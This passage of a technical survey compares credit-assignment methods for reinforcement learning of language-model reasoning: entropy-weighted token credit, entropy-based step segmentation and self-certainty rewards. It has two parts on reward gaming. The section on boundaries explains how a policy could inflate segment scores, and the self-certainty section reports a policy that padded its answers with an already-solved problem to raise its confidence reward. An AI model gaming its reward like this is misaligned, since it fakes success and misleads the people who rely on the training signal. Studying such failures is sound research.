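$$w_t=\frac{e^{\kappa s h_t}}{\frac1T\sum_{u=1}^{T}e^{\kappa s h_u}},\qquad \kappa=\log 4$$

For a five-token response with $h=1,\,0.5,\,0,\,0,\,0$, the exponentials are 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 if it succeeds and 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1, 1 if it fails. Their means are 1.8 and 0.75. The table uses the advantages from a group of four responses, one of which is correct.

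| Token | $h$ | Weight after success | Credit after success | Weight after failure | Credit after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.22 | +3.85 | 0.33 | −0.19 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1.11 | +1.92 | 0.67 | −0.38 |
| Each of the others | 0 | 0.56 | +0.96 | 1.33 | −0.77 |

Yeo and colleagues tested three ways of weighting tokens: favouring uncertain ones, favouring confident ones, and weighting all equally. They applied these separately to successes and failures, testing all nine combinations. Each cell gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, first for Qwen3-4B-Base and then for Qwen3-8B-Base.

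| Reinforcement favours | Penalties favour confident tokens | Equal penalties | Penalties favour uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain tokens | 31.00 / 34.02 | 26.73 / 32.14 | 25.36 / 29.77 |
| All equally | 26.08 / 30.55 | 24.48 / 26.78 | 22.89 / 27.48 |
| Confident tokens | 23.99 / 27.80 | 23.07 / 25.26 | 22.56 / 24.63 |

With the 4B model, moving penalties towards confident tokens helped in every comparison. The same was true of the 8B model, with one exception. When all tokens in successes got equal credit, penalising uncertain tokens more did slightly better than penalising all tokens equally, though penalising confident tokens more did better still. Giving uncertain tokens more weight in both successes and failures, as HAPO does, beat equal weighting on both models, but by less than asymmetric weighting did.

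The gain from asymmetric weighting also persisted when training was repeated. Over three runs with the 4B model, EAPO averaged 20.2 on AIME 2024 and GRPO averaged 12.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.7. The gains were smaller for models that already had extensive reasoning training, at about 2.0 points for Qwen3-4B and 1.0 for Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO.

LESS, an earlier method, also combines entropy with correctness, but it adjusts credit over whole low-entropy segments. Yeo and colleagues used it to train the 4B model. On the three AIME exams and HMMT 2026, another competition, the resulting model averaged 11.6, compared with 9.1 with GRPO and 16.6 with EAPO.

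Yeo and colleagues found some direct evidence that EAPO reduces confident failures. They used a language model to classify the strategy in each response, then measured how often trained policies repeated the untrained model's confident, failed strategies. GRPO policies did so 34.0% of the time, HAPO policies 34.2%, and EAPO policies 23.6%.

#### Why surprisal fails as a substitute

When Yeo and colleagues replaced entropy with the surprisal of the sampled token, the training reward collapsed to zero. The credit rule may explain why. Suppose half the responses are correct regardless of which token the policy samples at some position. A weight based on surprisal reinforces a rare token strongly after a success and penalises it only weakly after a failure, while a likely token is reinforced weakly and penalised strongly. On average, training makes the rare token more probable even though it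 is no better. With entropy, $h$ is the same for every token that could be sampled at a position, so this bias largely disappears.

#### A weight that the gradient can reach

*ACPO* measures uncertainty by $\delta$, the total probability of all tokens except the most likely one. Unlike most methods, it lets the gradient pass through the weight whenever the policy sampled its most likely token. In a successful response, the weight is $2+\delta$. Differentiating it adds a term that opposes reinforcement, and at the start of an update the two combine to give

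$$(2+\delta)-2(1-\delta)=3\delta$$

In a failed response, the written weight is $1-\delta$ and the effective weight is about $3(1-\delta)$. ACPO uses the same effective weights with a stop-gradient for other sampled tokens. A token with probability 0.99 therefore gets a weight of 0.03 after a success and 2.97 after a failure, a much stronger contrast than in EAPO.

ACPO builds on SAPO, a variant of GRPO that limits updates smoothly instead of by clipping. On six mathematics and coding benchmarks, ACPO raised SAPO's average score from 31.5 to 35.2 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 33.5 to 36.4 with Qwen3-8B-Base.

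The paper's ablations are harder to reconcile with its theory. On AIME 2024, the 8B model scored 34.3 with the full method, 29.1 with uniform credit, and 27.3 with detached weights of $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. The detached weights divide credit in the same proportions as the full method's effective weights. The two sets differ by a common factor of 3, which Adam largely cancels. The 7-point gap between them may therefore come from how the weights behave later in an update, when the simple formula no longer holds, or partly from chance. With eight attempts at each of 30 problems, sampling alone gives each score an error of up to about 3 points.

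### What a penalty does to the alternatives

Both sides appeal to the same property of a penalty. When training lowers the probability of the sampled token, the logit of every other token $v$ rises in proportion to its current probability $p_v$. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the ratio between two unsampled tokens changes to

$$\frac{p_v'}{p_u'}=\frac{p_v}{p_u}\,e^{\beta(p_v-p_u)}$$

The likelier alternative gains more, and a stronger penalty increases its lead. Suppose the policy samples A from the following distribution and the response fails:

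| Penalty strength | A | B | C | Ratio of B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| $\beta=1$ | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| $\beta=3$ | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 3.6 |

The strong penalty lowers A's probability by 0.36, and almost all of that goes to B. Yeo and colleagues prove that a stronger penalty never increases the entropy among the unsampled tokens. They conclude that training should penalise uncertain positions lightly, to keep options like C available. At a confident position, the alternatives have tiny probabilities, so a penalty hardly changes the ratios between them.

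He and colleagues see the same shift as a benefit, because it moves probability from a failed option to other plausible ones. Whether the shift helps depends on whether B is better than C, which entropy doesn't measure. The proof also covers only one update at one position, whereas training averages over many responses.

Yeo and colleagues offer another argument, that failures are most informative where the policy was confident. They consider a choice between two options where the policy's probability for each option is also the chance that the option is correct. With a 50/50 choice, success and failure each provide 0.69 nats of information. With a 99/1 choice, a success provides 0.01 nats and a failure provides 2.31.

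That holds if each decision has its own outcome, but all the decisions in a long response share one. Suppose a response contains one 50/50 choice and 20 choices that are each 99% likely to be right, and a single wrong choice makes it fail. It fails 59% of the time. When it fails, there is an 85% chance that the 50/50 choice was wrong, compared with 1.7% for each confident choice. If the policy's confidence is accurate, as Yeo and colleagues assume, most of the blame should fall on the uncertain token. Penalising confident tokens makes more sense if the policy is overconfident, as it was in the 28 failed attempts at the minimum problem.

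### Where the disagreement comes from

*ACPO* reports gains from asymmetric weighting on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same model He and colleagues used for their four-group experiment, so the choice of model does not explain the difference in results.

In tests by Yeo and colleagues, HAPO did not improve on GRPO. It averaged 24.0 with the 4B model and 26.8 with the 8B model, compared with 24.5 and 26.8 for GRPO. This may be partly because HAPO adjusts credit only slightly, with its largest weight never more than 1.22 times its smallest. When Yeo and colleagues limited this ratio to 2 in EAPO, the 4B model scored 10.7 on AIME 2025, barely above the 10.4 for uniform credit. A limit of 4 gave 17.1.

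#### Training on one group at a time

He and colleagues tested which tokens a policy learns most from when it trains on those tokens alone, whereas the nine combinations show the best way to divide credit when every token contributes. Training only on confident tokens in failed responses improved accuracy, but more slowly. These tokens could still be useful alongside reinforced successes.

Training on one of the four groups alone also means using only reinforcement or only penalties, so the experiment partly measures the effect of one-sided feedback. Under the derivation for detached weights, training only on successes and training only on failures move each position in the same direction on average. In the experiment, however, reinforcing confident tokens collapsed entropy and penalising them did not. The average includes rare tokens that a real batch may not contain. When the model gives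 one token a 99% probability and another 1%, nearly every sample is the likely token, so training only on successes keeps raising its probability and training only on failures keeps lowering it.

#### How much credit each side receives

EAPO keeps the total weight of each response fixed, but not the size of the update, because penalties on near-certain tokens hardly change the policy. In practice, shifting the penalty towards these tokens mostly weakens the penalty on the whole response. Suppose the top probabilities in the five-token example are 0.5, 0.9, 0.999, 0.999 and 0.999, with one alternative at each position. If we multiply each weight by the average push at its position, EAPO increases the total push after a success by 92% and reduces it after a failure by 57%.

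None of the nine combinations weakens all penalties by the same factor, so the experiments can't separate the benefit of directing penalties at confident tokens from the benefit of milder penalties.

In the same example, ACPO shifts the balance the other way, increasing the push by 17% after a success and by 83% after a failure. Both methods outperformed uniform credit, so neither milder nor stronger penalties can explain both gains. However, both reinforce confident tokens weakly and penalise them more strongly. In a short run with few rare draws, this keeps confident distributions from sharpening. Late in training, both methods kept entropy higher than their baselines did, so they may work by preserving exploration, even if many of the tokens they penalise were correct.

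Gu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*, show that changing the balance matters even when every token in a response gets the same credit. If a fraction $p$ of the responses to a prompt are correct, their method, AsymGRPO, sets the advantages to

$$A_+=\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{\beta_+},\qquad A_-=-\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\beta_-}$$

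Setting both exponents, $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$, to 0.5 gives GRPO, and setting both to 0 gives every success +1 and every failure −1. An experiment with Qwen3-4B started from the ±1 setting and raised one exponent at a time to 0.5. Raising $\beta_+$, which strengthens rare successes, increased entropy and raised average accuracy from 53.7 to 55.3. Raising $\beta_-$, which weakens penalties on hard prompts and strengthens them on easy ones, reduced entropy but also raised accuracy, to 54.5.

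Gu and colleagues call the entropy that the first change preserves "productive" and the entropy that the second removes "noisy". They assigned these labels after seeing that accuracy improved, so the labels describe the results but don't identify which uncertain tokens are useful. The experiment shows that higher entropy is not always better. Gu and colleagues also tested reversing how the reward depended on $p$ and, separately, how the penalty did. One reversal lowered entropy and the other raised it, and both gave lower accuracy than GRPO.

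They also found a possible drawback of penalties. Correct and incorrect responses often share long passages, so penalising a failure can make correct responses less likely too. Updates increased the probability of correct responses more as $\beta_-$ rose from 0 to 0.5, but at 0.75 the gain was smaller than with no adjustment.

The best setting, $\beta_+=0.9$ and $\beta_-=0.4$, scored 59.4, compared with 56.5 for GRPO and 58.8 for GRPO with DAPO's higher clipping limit. Raising $\beta_-$ from 0.4 to 0.5 reduced the score to 56.6. Such a large drop from a small change suggests that part of the best setting's lead is due to chance.

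#### The length of training

EAPO's large gains may reflect faster early learning, because Yeo and colleagues trained their base models on only 12,800 responses. The four-group experiment used about 246,000 per run, and HAPO's main run with the 7B model used about 901,000. Qwen3-8B-Base reached 24.1 on AIME 2024 with EAPO, compared with 15.4 with GRPO under the same conditions. In the much longer runs of Wang and colleagues, the same model reached 33.3 with DAPO and uniform credit.

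Penalising confident tokens works especially well in short training runs, because they include few of the rare failed draws that would cancel much of the benefit. Repeating the nine combinations over several hundred thousand responses would show whether the advantage lasts.

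## Using entropy to divide a response into steps

Token weights only rescale the credit that comes from the final answer. Some methods also score the reasoning itself, which requires choosing how much text to score at a time. A process reward model scores a stretch of text, and VinePPO compares the chance of success before and after a stretch. Scoring after every token would be the most precise, but each extra score requires another call to the scoring model or another set of continuations.

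Where the boundaries fall affects the credit each step gets. For example, a good decision might raise the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, and an error a few lines later might lower it to 0.5 again. If both are in one segment, the change over that segment is zero and neither gets credit. If a boundary separates them, the decision gets +0.3 and the error gets −0.3. The changes add up to the same total wherever the boundaries are, so the boundaries determine only how finely a method can divide that total.

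One way to divide a response is to cut it at high-entropy tokens, where the model is uncertain what comes next. Paragraph breaks and fixed lengths are simpler boundaries, but a line break is often just formatting, and a fixed length can end in the middle of a calculation. If the chance of success changes mainly at uncertain tokens, the confident text between two of them can share a single score with little loss. Resampling measurements by Zhao and colleagues support this assumption for one base model, in which the least uncertain 60% of tokens held almost none of the forking value.

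### A worked example

Suppose a policy has to count the integers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or 5, and it writes:

"First count the multiples of 2, which gives 50. Then count the multiples of 5, which gives 20. Adding them gives 70. However, we counted multiples of 10 twice, so subtract 10. The answer is 60."

If each word or number is one token and we ignore punctuation, the response has 36 tokens. Let the five highest entropies be as follows:

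| Position | Token | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 1.6 |
| 2 | count | 1.2 |
| 19 | Adding | 1.3 |
| 23 | However | 1.5 |
| 24 | we | 1.1 |

A typical procedure goes through these peaks from left to right and drops any too close to the start or to the last peak it kept. With a minimum distance of four tokens, it drops "First", "count" and "we". It then cuts before "Adding" and "However", which leaves three segments. One way to score them is to measure the probability the policy gives to the correct answer, 60, at each boundary. Suppose this probability is 0.20 before the response begins.

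| Segment | Probability of 60 at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "First count … gives 20" | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| "Adding them gives 70" | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| "However … is 60" | 0.95 | +0.65 |

The mistake gets a negative score although the final answer is correct, which GRPO's single advantage can't express.

The result is sensitive to the minimum distance. If the minimum were five tokens, the procedure would drop "However", which comes four tokens after "Adding", and keep "we", which comes five tokens after "Adding". "However", which begins the correction, would then share a segment with the mistake, even though it has higher entropy than either peak the procedure kept.

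### Where to cut

The earliest methods use the probability of the sampled token, so they measure surprisal rather than entropy. *AdaptiveStep* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cuts a response wherever that probability is among the lowest 2%, and uses the resulting steps to train a process reward model. In its mathematics data, only 2.7% of these low-confidence tokens were newlines, while 29% were conjunctions and 21% were in mathematical expressions.

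*Segment Policy Optimization* (SPO; Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides a response so that each segment contains the same number of uncertain tokens, usually five. A token counts as uncertain if its probability was below a threshold. SPO therefore places no boundaries in a long passage that has no uncertain tokens, which avoids sampling continuations where the chance of success can hardly have changed.

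When a confident policy samples a rare token, the token's surprisal is high but the entropy at that position is low, so entropy alone doesn't reveal it. This does less harm when entropy is used to divide a response into steps than when it is used to mask tokens, because the segment containing the rare token still gets credit for the improvement, although that credit is shared with the neighbouring tokens.

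Four later methods use entropy, in quite different ways:

- PRPO, from Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, takes the five highest peaks in a response and requires them to be at least ten tokens apart. It filters from left to right, as in the worked example, and does not replace the peaks it drops. If the five peaks cluster, the response may end up with only one or two cuts.
- GRPO-VPS, from Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO-VPS*, balances segments as SPO does, but it counts high-entropy tokens and puts about four in each segment.
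- SAPO, from Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning*, ends a segment at every token whose entropy is in the top 30% of the response. It shares only its acronym with the variant of GRPO that ACPO extends.
- Attribution-based credit, from Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pinpointing Crucial Steps*, starts from the top 5% of tokens and keeps only words that signal a transition, such as "thus" or "first". It also enforces a minimum interval and moves each cut to a sentence boundary. Its acronym is ACPO too, but it is unrelated to the asymmetric method of that name.

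The table compares the segments these rules would produce in a 1,000-token response, and how each method scores them.

| Method | Average segment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveStep | About 50 tokens | Whether any of 8 continuations succeeds |
| SPO | Varies | Change in success rate, from 9 continuations per boundary |
| Attribution-based credit | At least a sentence | Change in the likelihood of the known answer |
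| PRPO | About 170 tokens or more | Process reward model |
| GRPO-VPS | About 80 tokens | Change in the probability of the known answer |
| SAPO | About 3 tokens | Learned value function |

With a boundary at 30% of tokens, SAPO's segments average 3.3 tokens, the length of a short phrase, although Gao and colleagues describe them as coherent reasoning steps. SAPO is therefore closer to a token-level method that skips the confident tokens than to one that scores steps.

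Luo and colleagues' proof that the first token of a step has the highest entropy, which would make entropy peaks natural boundaries, assumes that the first token is at least as uncertain as the second, and makes similar assumptions about later tokens. The rest of the proof uses the fact that extra context cannot raise entropy on average. The assumption often fails. In "The answer is 60", for example, the opening words may be nearly certain and the number uncertain. Liu and colleagues found that a fifth of the low-confidence tokens they identified were inside mathematical expressions.

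### How a segment's score becomes credit

GRPO-VPS adds the change in the policy's probability of the known answer to an ordinary group advantage:

$$\tilde A_k = \Big(R-\mathrm{mean}(R)\Big)+1.2\,\big(C_k-C_{k-1}\big)$$

where $C_k$ is the probability after segment $k$. All tokens in the segment get $\tilde A_k$. If the worked example is the only correct response out of four, the first term is 0.75 and the three segments get 1.11, 0.51 and 1.53. Training still reinforces the mistake, but only a third as strongly as the correction.

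PRPO scores each segment between 0 and 1 with a separate 7-billion-parameter model. It subtracts 0.5 from the score, divides by 0.289 (the standard deviation of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1), and adds the response's reward minus the group mean. Correct responses get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get −1, so if one response out of four is correct, PRPO adds 1.5 to each segment of the correct response and subtracts 0.5 from each segment of the wrong ones. A segment that scores 0.9 in a wrong response gets 1.38 − 0.5 = +0.88, so training reinforces it even though the final answer was wrong. GRPO-VPS would reinforce such a segment only if it greatly raised the probability of the correct answer.

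In SAPO, a value function predicts the chance of success at each segment boundary, and training corrects its predictions only there. Every token in a segment gets the same advantage. SAPO also replaces the tokens' separate probability ratios with their geometric mean, so clipping applies to the whole segment. Going back to separate ratios lowered accuracy on Geo3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, from 52.8 to 47.9.

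#### Branching at uncertain tokens

A method can start several continuations from the same point in a response and compare how often they succeed, rather than scoring a finished response. Guo and colleagues do this for long responses using a tree that branches every 30 tokens. Each of the first two segments has six alternatives, and each of these leads to six more. ETTRL and EDU-PRM, which Ding and colleagues cite in support of entropy cuts, instead branch at entropy peaks.

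A poor branching point is less harmful than a poor boundary between steps. If a method branches at a choice between two synonyms, both sets of continuations succeed about equally often, so apart from sampling noise neither word gets much credit. This wastes computation, but a poor boundary can put a mistake and its correction in the same step and so give them the same score.

### Whether entropy finds better boundaries

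Gao and colleagues checked their boundaries against a value function's predictions. They measured how often large jumps in predicted value occurred among tokens above an entropy threshold, then divided that by the rate among all tokens. This ratio was above 1 for the most uncertain tokens and rose with the threshold, so large jumps were more common where the policy was uncertain.

A ratio above 1 is a modest requirement. If 10% of all tokens have large jumps, a ratio of 2 means that 80% of the selected tokens have no large jump. The jumps also come from a trained network rather than sampled continuations, so the network's output could jump at words such as "however" even when the real chance of success hasn't changed. The result agrees with the resampling measurements of Zhao and colleagues, which avoid this problem.

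Gao and colleagues tested the boundaries more directly by training a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with four ways of dividing responses. The table also includes their results for the untrained model and for GRPO.

| Boundaries | Geo3K | LogicVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newlines | 41.6 | 46.1 | 42.1 |
| Numbered steps that the prompt asks for | 41.6 | 48.1 | 42.8 |
| Equal numbers of low-probability tokens | 44.4 | 45.0 | 41.6 |
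| Top 30% by entropy | 52.8 | 47.3 | 45.8 |
| GRPO, no segments | 51.6 | 45.9 | 44.8 |
| Untrained model | 42.6 | 39.2 | 30.6 |

Entropy boundaries did best on two of the three benchmarks, and numbered steps did best on LogicVista. The 8-point lead on Geo3K is weaker evidence for entropy boundaries than it looks. The model trained on Geo3K problems, yet with newlines or numbered steps it did slightly worse on them than before training, so something other than imprecise credit probably went wrong in those runs. Gao and colleagues also used the Geo3K test set to compare different percentages of positions to use as boundaries, and 30% did best. The entropy rule makes segments of about three tokens, while a numbered step is usually far longer, so the gain may come from having more boundaries rather than from where they are placed. The comparison does not include random boundaries at 30% of positions,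 which would separate these two explanations.

Ding and colleagues did test random boundaries, and their results show the largest differences. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 64.4 on MATH when trained with entropy boundaries, 29.8 with segments of equal length and 2.4 with random boundaries. It scored 61.2 when trained with GRPO, and 49.8 without training but with four worked examples in its prompt. They explain that a badly placed segment mixes correct and incorrect reasoning, so any score is wrong for part of it.

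That would make credit noisier, but it hardly explains a score of 2.4, which means the policy had stopped solving even easy problems. PRPO training can collapse for other reasons. When Ding and colleagues normalised segment scores within each group instead of using fixed constants, accuracy fell to nearly zero from the sixth epoch. They still report 64.0 for that run, which must come from before the collapse. If the score for random boundaries comes from after a collapse, the comparison reflects the stability of the runs much more than the quality of the boundaries. Entropy boundaries beat GRPO by 3.2 points on 500 problems, which is about one standard error.

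Guo and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, with a 1.1-billion-parameter model on grade-school arithmetic. SPO's segments did better than segments cut at line breaks or at fixed lengths. The fixed-length version had a larger sampling budget, so having more boundaries can't explain SPO's lead over it. Cutting after every two low-probability tokens did slightly better than cutting after every five, and cutting after every hundred did much worse.

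The results also suggest that most of SPO's gain comes from its token mask rather than from segmentation. With this mask, SPO updates only the low-probability tokens in each segment. Plain GRPO scored 45.7, GRPO with the mask scored 53.6, and the full method scored 56.7. The mask alone, which needs neither segments nor extra continuations, therefore accounts for about 70% of the improvement.

In GRPO-VPS, the model learned faster and reached higher accuracy when responses were divided by uncertainty than when they were divided into six equal segments. Wang, Zhu and colleagues chose six to give the fixed rule more segments than the uncertainty-based rule. But if their listed threshold of 0.95 is a percentile, their settings imply one segment per 80 tokens, or about 30 segments in a response of 2,400 tokens, the trained policy's average on MATH. The uncertainty-based rule may therefore have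 done better because it made shorter segments.

#### Results without entropy boundaries

Other methods do well with simpler boundaries. For long reasoning, Guo and colleagues switched to segments of fixed length, because a long segment almost always contains some uncertain tokens. With responses limited to about 2,000 tokens, their tree method scored 73.6 on MATH500, compared with 62.0 for GRPO. *PACR* (2025) also measures confidence in the known answer after each step, but starts a new step at every newline or full stop.

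Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut roughly every 350 tokens and move each cut to the next newline. Their aim is to shorten responses, so they penalise the steps that add least to the log-probability of the correct answer. On six benchmarks, this cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response from 9,988 to 4,367 tokens and raised accuracy from 42.3 to 46.5. They also tried other boundaries:

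| Boundaries | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| About 350 tokens | 86.5 | 23.3 |
| Transition words | 85.7 | 23.3 |
| Newlines | 84.4 | 22.5 |
| Single sentences | 79.3 | 21.3 |

They did not test entropy boundaries. The top two rows differ only slightly, which suggests that cutting at words such as "however", as attribution-based credit does, has little benefit over a fixed budget, at least for this purpose.

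Their scores also identified useful steps, even though the cuts were arbitrary. When Li, Li and colleagues deleted a step from a correct response and let the model continue from there, accuracy fell by 11.6 points for high-scoring steps, 5.5 for random steps and 1.3 for low-scoring ones. So a segment can be informative without beginning at a decision, if it is long enough to contain one and short enough not to contain many.

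Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 34.2 with attribution-based credit, compared with 23.3 with GRPO. But Luo and colleagues also changed the training schedule and the data, and they did not test their step boundaries separately.

### When the policy changes and the boundaries move

Entropy boundaries can move during training because they come from the policy being trained. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that entropy may fall during training and make the peaks less reliable. In response, they cite *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, in which Wang, Yu and colleagues found that tokens with high initial entropy tend to increase in entropy during training, while other tokens change little. In those experiments, most positions in the top fifth by entropy also stayed there.

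PRPO ranks tokens by entropy within each response, so a general fall in entropy would have little effect on where it cuts. If every entropy halved, the cuts would stay where they were. They move only if the order changes, and the earlier finding is weak evidence about the order at the very top. In a 1,000-token response, the top fifth contains 200 tokens, and PRPO uses only five of them. A token could drop from third place to thirtieth, where PRPO would no longer cut, and still be in the top fifth.

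The training conditions also differ. Wang, Yu and colleagues used DAPO, while PRPO's experiments used the symmetric clipping limit of 0.2, which makes entropy collapse more likely. Ding and colleagues rely on the earlier finding and do not report how the entropy peaks behaved in their own runs.

Entropy peaks may mark decisions less often as training continues, even if they become more pronounced. Entropy falls as the model learns to choose a good method over a bad one. But training doesn't consistently favor either of two equally likely synonyms, so they can stay equally likely indefinitely. Training therefore tends to remove the peaks at resolved decisions and leave those at choices of wording. Losing a boundary at a resolved decision does little harm, but the remaining boundaries may become less reliable signs of where the reasoning changes direction.

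Checking this would require resampling at a policy's entropy peaks at several stages of training. Gao and colleagues come closest, finding that the link between entropy and jumps in value grew slightly stronger over training. However, they froze the policy for this measurement to keep the value estimates accurate, so the trend reflects the value function improving and doesn't show what happens when the policy changes.

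### How a policy could gain by moving its boundaries

Because the boundaries move with the model's entropy, training may also reward the model for shifting them. Whether this incentive exists depends on how a method combines the segment scores. A stop-gradient can't remove it, because the cuts already pass no gradient.

If each score is a change in the chance of success, or in the probability of the answer, the scores add up to the same total wherever the response is cut, so the policy can't increase its reward by moving the cuts. If the scores are averaged, it can. In the worked example, the changes add up to 0.75. Their average is 0.25 over three segments, but it rises to 0.75 if the policy writes confidently enough for the response to be one segment.

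Summing or averaging absolute scores, like those from a process reward model, makes the result depend on how the response is divided. Suppose a response has a good segment that scores 0.9 and a bad one that scores 0.3. If a few uncertain word choices split the good segment into three that each score 0.9, the sum rises from 1.2 to 3.0 and the average from 0.6 to 0.75, although the reasoning is the same. One baseline in *PRPO* adds the average process score to the reward for the whole response, so it would have this weakness if it used entropy to divide responses into segments.

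Counting only improvements creates another loophole. If the probability of the answer goes from 0.2 to 0.6, back to 0.2 and up to 0.6 again, the rises add up to 0.8, twice the net gain. Li, Li and colleagues close this loophole by rewarding a step only for how far it raises the probability above its previous best, which gives a total of 0.4.

PRPO and GRPO-VPS give each token the score of its own segment instead of adding or averaging the scores. This limits the gain from creating more segments, but a mistake can still share the credit for its correction if both fall in the same segment. In the worked example, there is a cut before "However" because the policy was uncertain about writing that word. If it had written "However" and the words after it with near certainty, the mistake and the correction would have formed a single segment with a change of +0.45. Under GRPO-VPS, the credit for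 "Adding them gives 70" would then rise from 0.51 to 1.29. Mistakes get the most credit in responses where the wording makes the correction predictable, so training could favour making routine mistakes and confidently fixing them.

None of the papers on these methods reports such behaviour, but it could have gone unnoticed because they do not track the number or position of the boundaries during training. Some report other problems with training on segment scores. When Ding and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on process scores alone, its responses shrank to short, meaningless strings. They attribute this to low scores on early segments, which make the policy less likely to reach the better segments that follow. In GRPO-VPS, accuracy was 50.1 with segment scores alone, 68.8 with the outcome alone and 72.0 with both.

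Fixed token budgets remove most of the policy's influence over the step boundaries, since its uncertainty no longer affects where they fall. Another option is to compute the entropies with a frozen copy of the model, which improved token selection in supervised fine-tuning. Training the same policy once with boundaries from the current model and once with boundaries from a frozen copy would show how much it matters that the boundaries shift during training, but none of these experiments includes that comparison.

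## Training with the model's confidence as the reward

Intuitor (Zhao, Kang and colleagues) trains a model using GRPO with self-certainty as the only reward and no checker. Self-certainty rises as the policy's next-token distributions become more concentrated.

Suppose four responses to a problem have self-certainties of 56, 54, 53 and 53. GRPO subtracts the mean, 54, and divides by the standard deviation, 1.22, which gives advantages of 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. It then reinforces every token of the first response equally strongly whether its answer is right or wrong. Scores of 54.02, 54.00, 53.99 and 53.99 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences.

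Zhao, Kang and colleagues expected confidence to track correctness because language models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar problems, and because Kang and colleagues had already used self-certainty to pick the best of several sampled answers. They also thought a model could become more certain by writing out its reasoning in more detail. But training, unlike picking among finished answers, changes the model, so it can also change the relationship between confidence and correctness that made the picking work.

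They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset. The table includes a variant of GRPO that rewards the most common answer in the group. The last two columns are programming benchmarks.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| GRPO, reference answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| GRPO, most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
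| Intuitor | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Intuitor came close to GRPO on mathematics without using any reference answers, and it did better than GRPO on code. With the 7B and 14B versions of the model, it matched or slightly beat GRPO on MATH500.

Some of these gains come from answering in the expected format. In one of the paper's programming examples, the GRPO-trained model returned the placeholder "YOUR CODE HERE", while the Intuitor model wrote a plan and then a program. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on confidence rewards and separated format from correctness. The table gives counts of the model's responses to the MATH500 problems.

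| Training steps | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

In the first 20 steps, the number of correctly formatted right answers rose by 28, but the model solved two fewer problems. (Zhang and colleagues give the last total as 235, which is the number of wrong answers in their own breakdown.)

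### Confidence as a loss and as a reward

As with entropy in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, training can raise self-certainty in two ways. It can sharpen the next-token distributions along the text the policy has written, or make confident responses more probable. Intuitor does only the second.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues also tried using negative self-certainty as an ordinary loss. Accuracy rose at first, but then the model collapsed. Intuitor stayed stable in the same comparison and reached higher accuracy.

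The derivative of self-certainty may explain why the direct loss is so destructive. At each position, the loss pushes the logit of token $j$ up by $p_j-1/V$, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the likelier token gets a push of 0.49 when the probabilities are 99/1, and 0.499 when they are 99.9/0.1. Minimising entropy instead would give pushes of 0.045 and 0.007. The push from self-certainty therefore doesn't fade as the policy becomes certain, and it is the same whether or not the likelier token is a mistake.

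With a policy gradient, the certainty at a token's own position cancels on average, as an uncapped entropy bonus does, so the token gets credit only for the certainty of the text that follows it. The model still ends up just as confident, but it gets there more slowly.

#### Scoring with a frozen model

Using a frozen model to compute the weights helped in supervised fine-tuning, but using one to score confidence made the reward easier to exploit. When Zhao, Kang and colleagues scored responses with the original model, the policy learned after about 100 updates to append an extra, already-solved problem to its answer. The added text was easy to predict, so it raised the average confidence. Response length jumped and accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current policy avoided this in their comparison.

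Freezing the scorer stops the policy from changing the score of a given text, but the policy can still choose a different text. With a current scorer the policy can do both, so it is not obvious why a current scorer should be safer, and the same paper contains a counterexample. With the original settings, Qwen2.5-7B tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, and training with the current scorer made this worse. Zhao, Kang and colleagues stabilised the run by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling more responses per problem.

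### Why accuracy can rise and then collapse

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Intuitor on three models in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*. Accuracy rose early and then declined on all three. With Qwen3-1.7B, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 at step 30 to 61.5 at step 80, while accuracy on MATH fell from 73.4% to zero. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy also fell to zero as self-certainty rose.

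Zhao, Kang and colleagues had reported steady improvement on that same Llama model, but their runs may have ended before performance began to decline. Although both groups made one pass over the MATH training problems, Lu and colleagues used smaller batches and so made 115 updates, compared with 58 in the standard Intuitor recipe for small models. They also used a peak learning rate that had made Qwen2.5-7B deteriorate in the original experiments.

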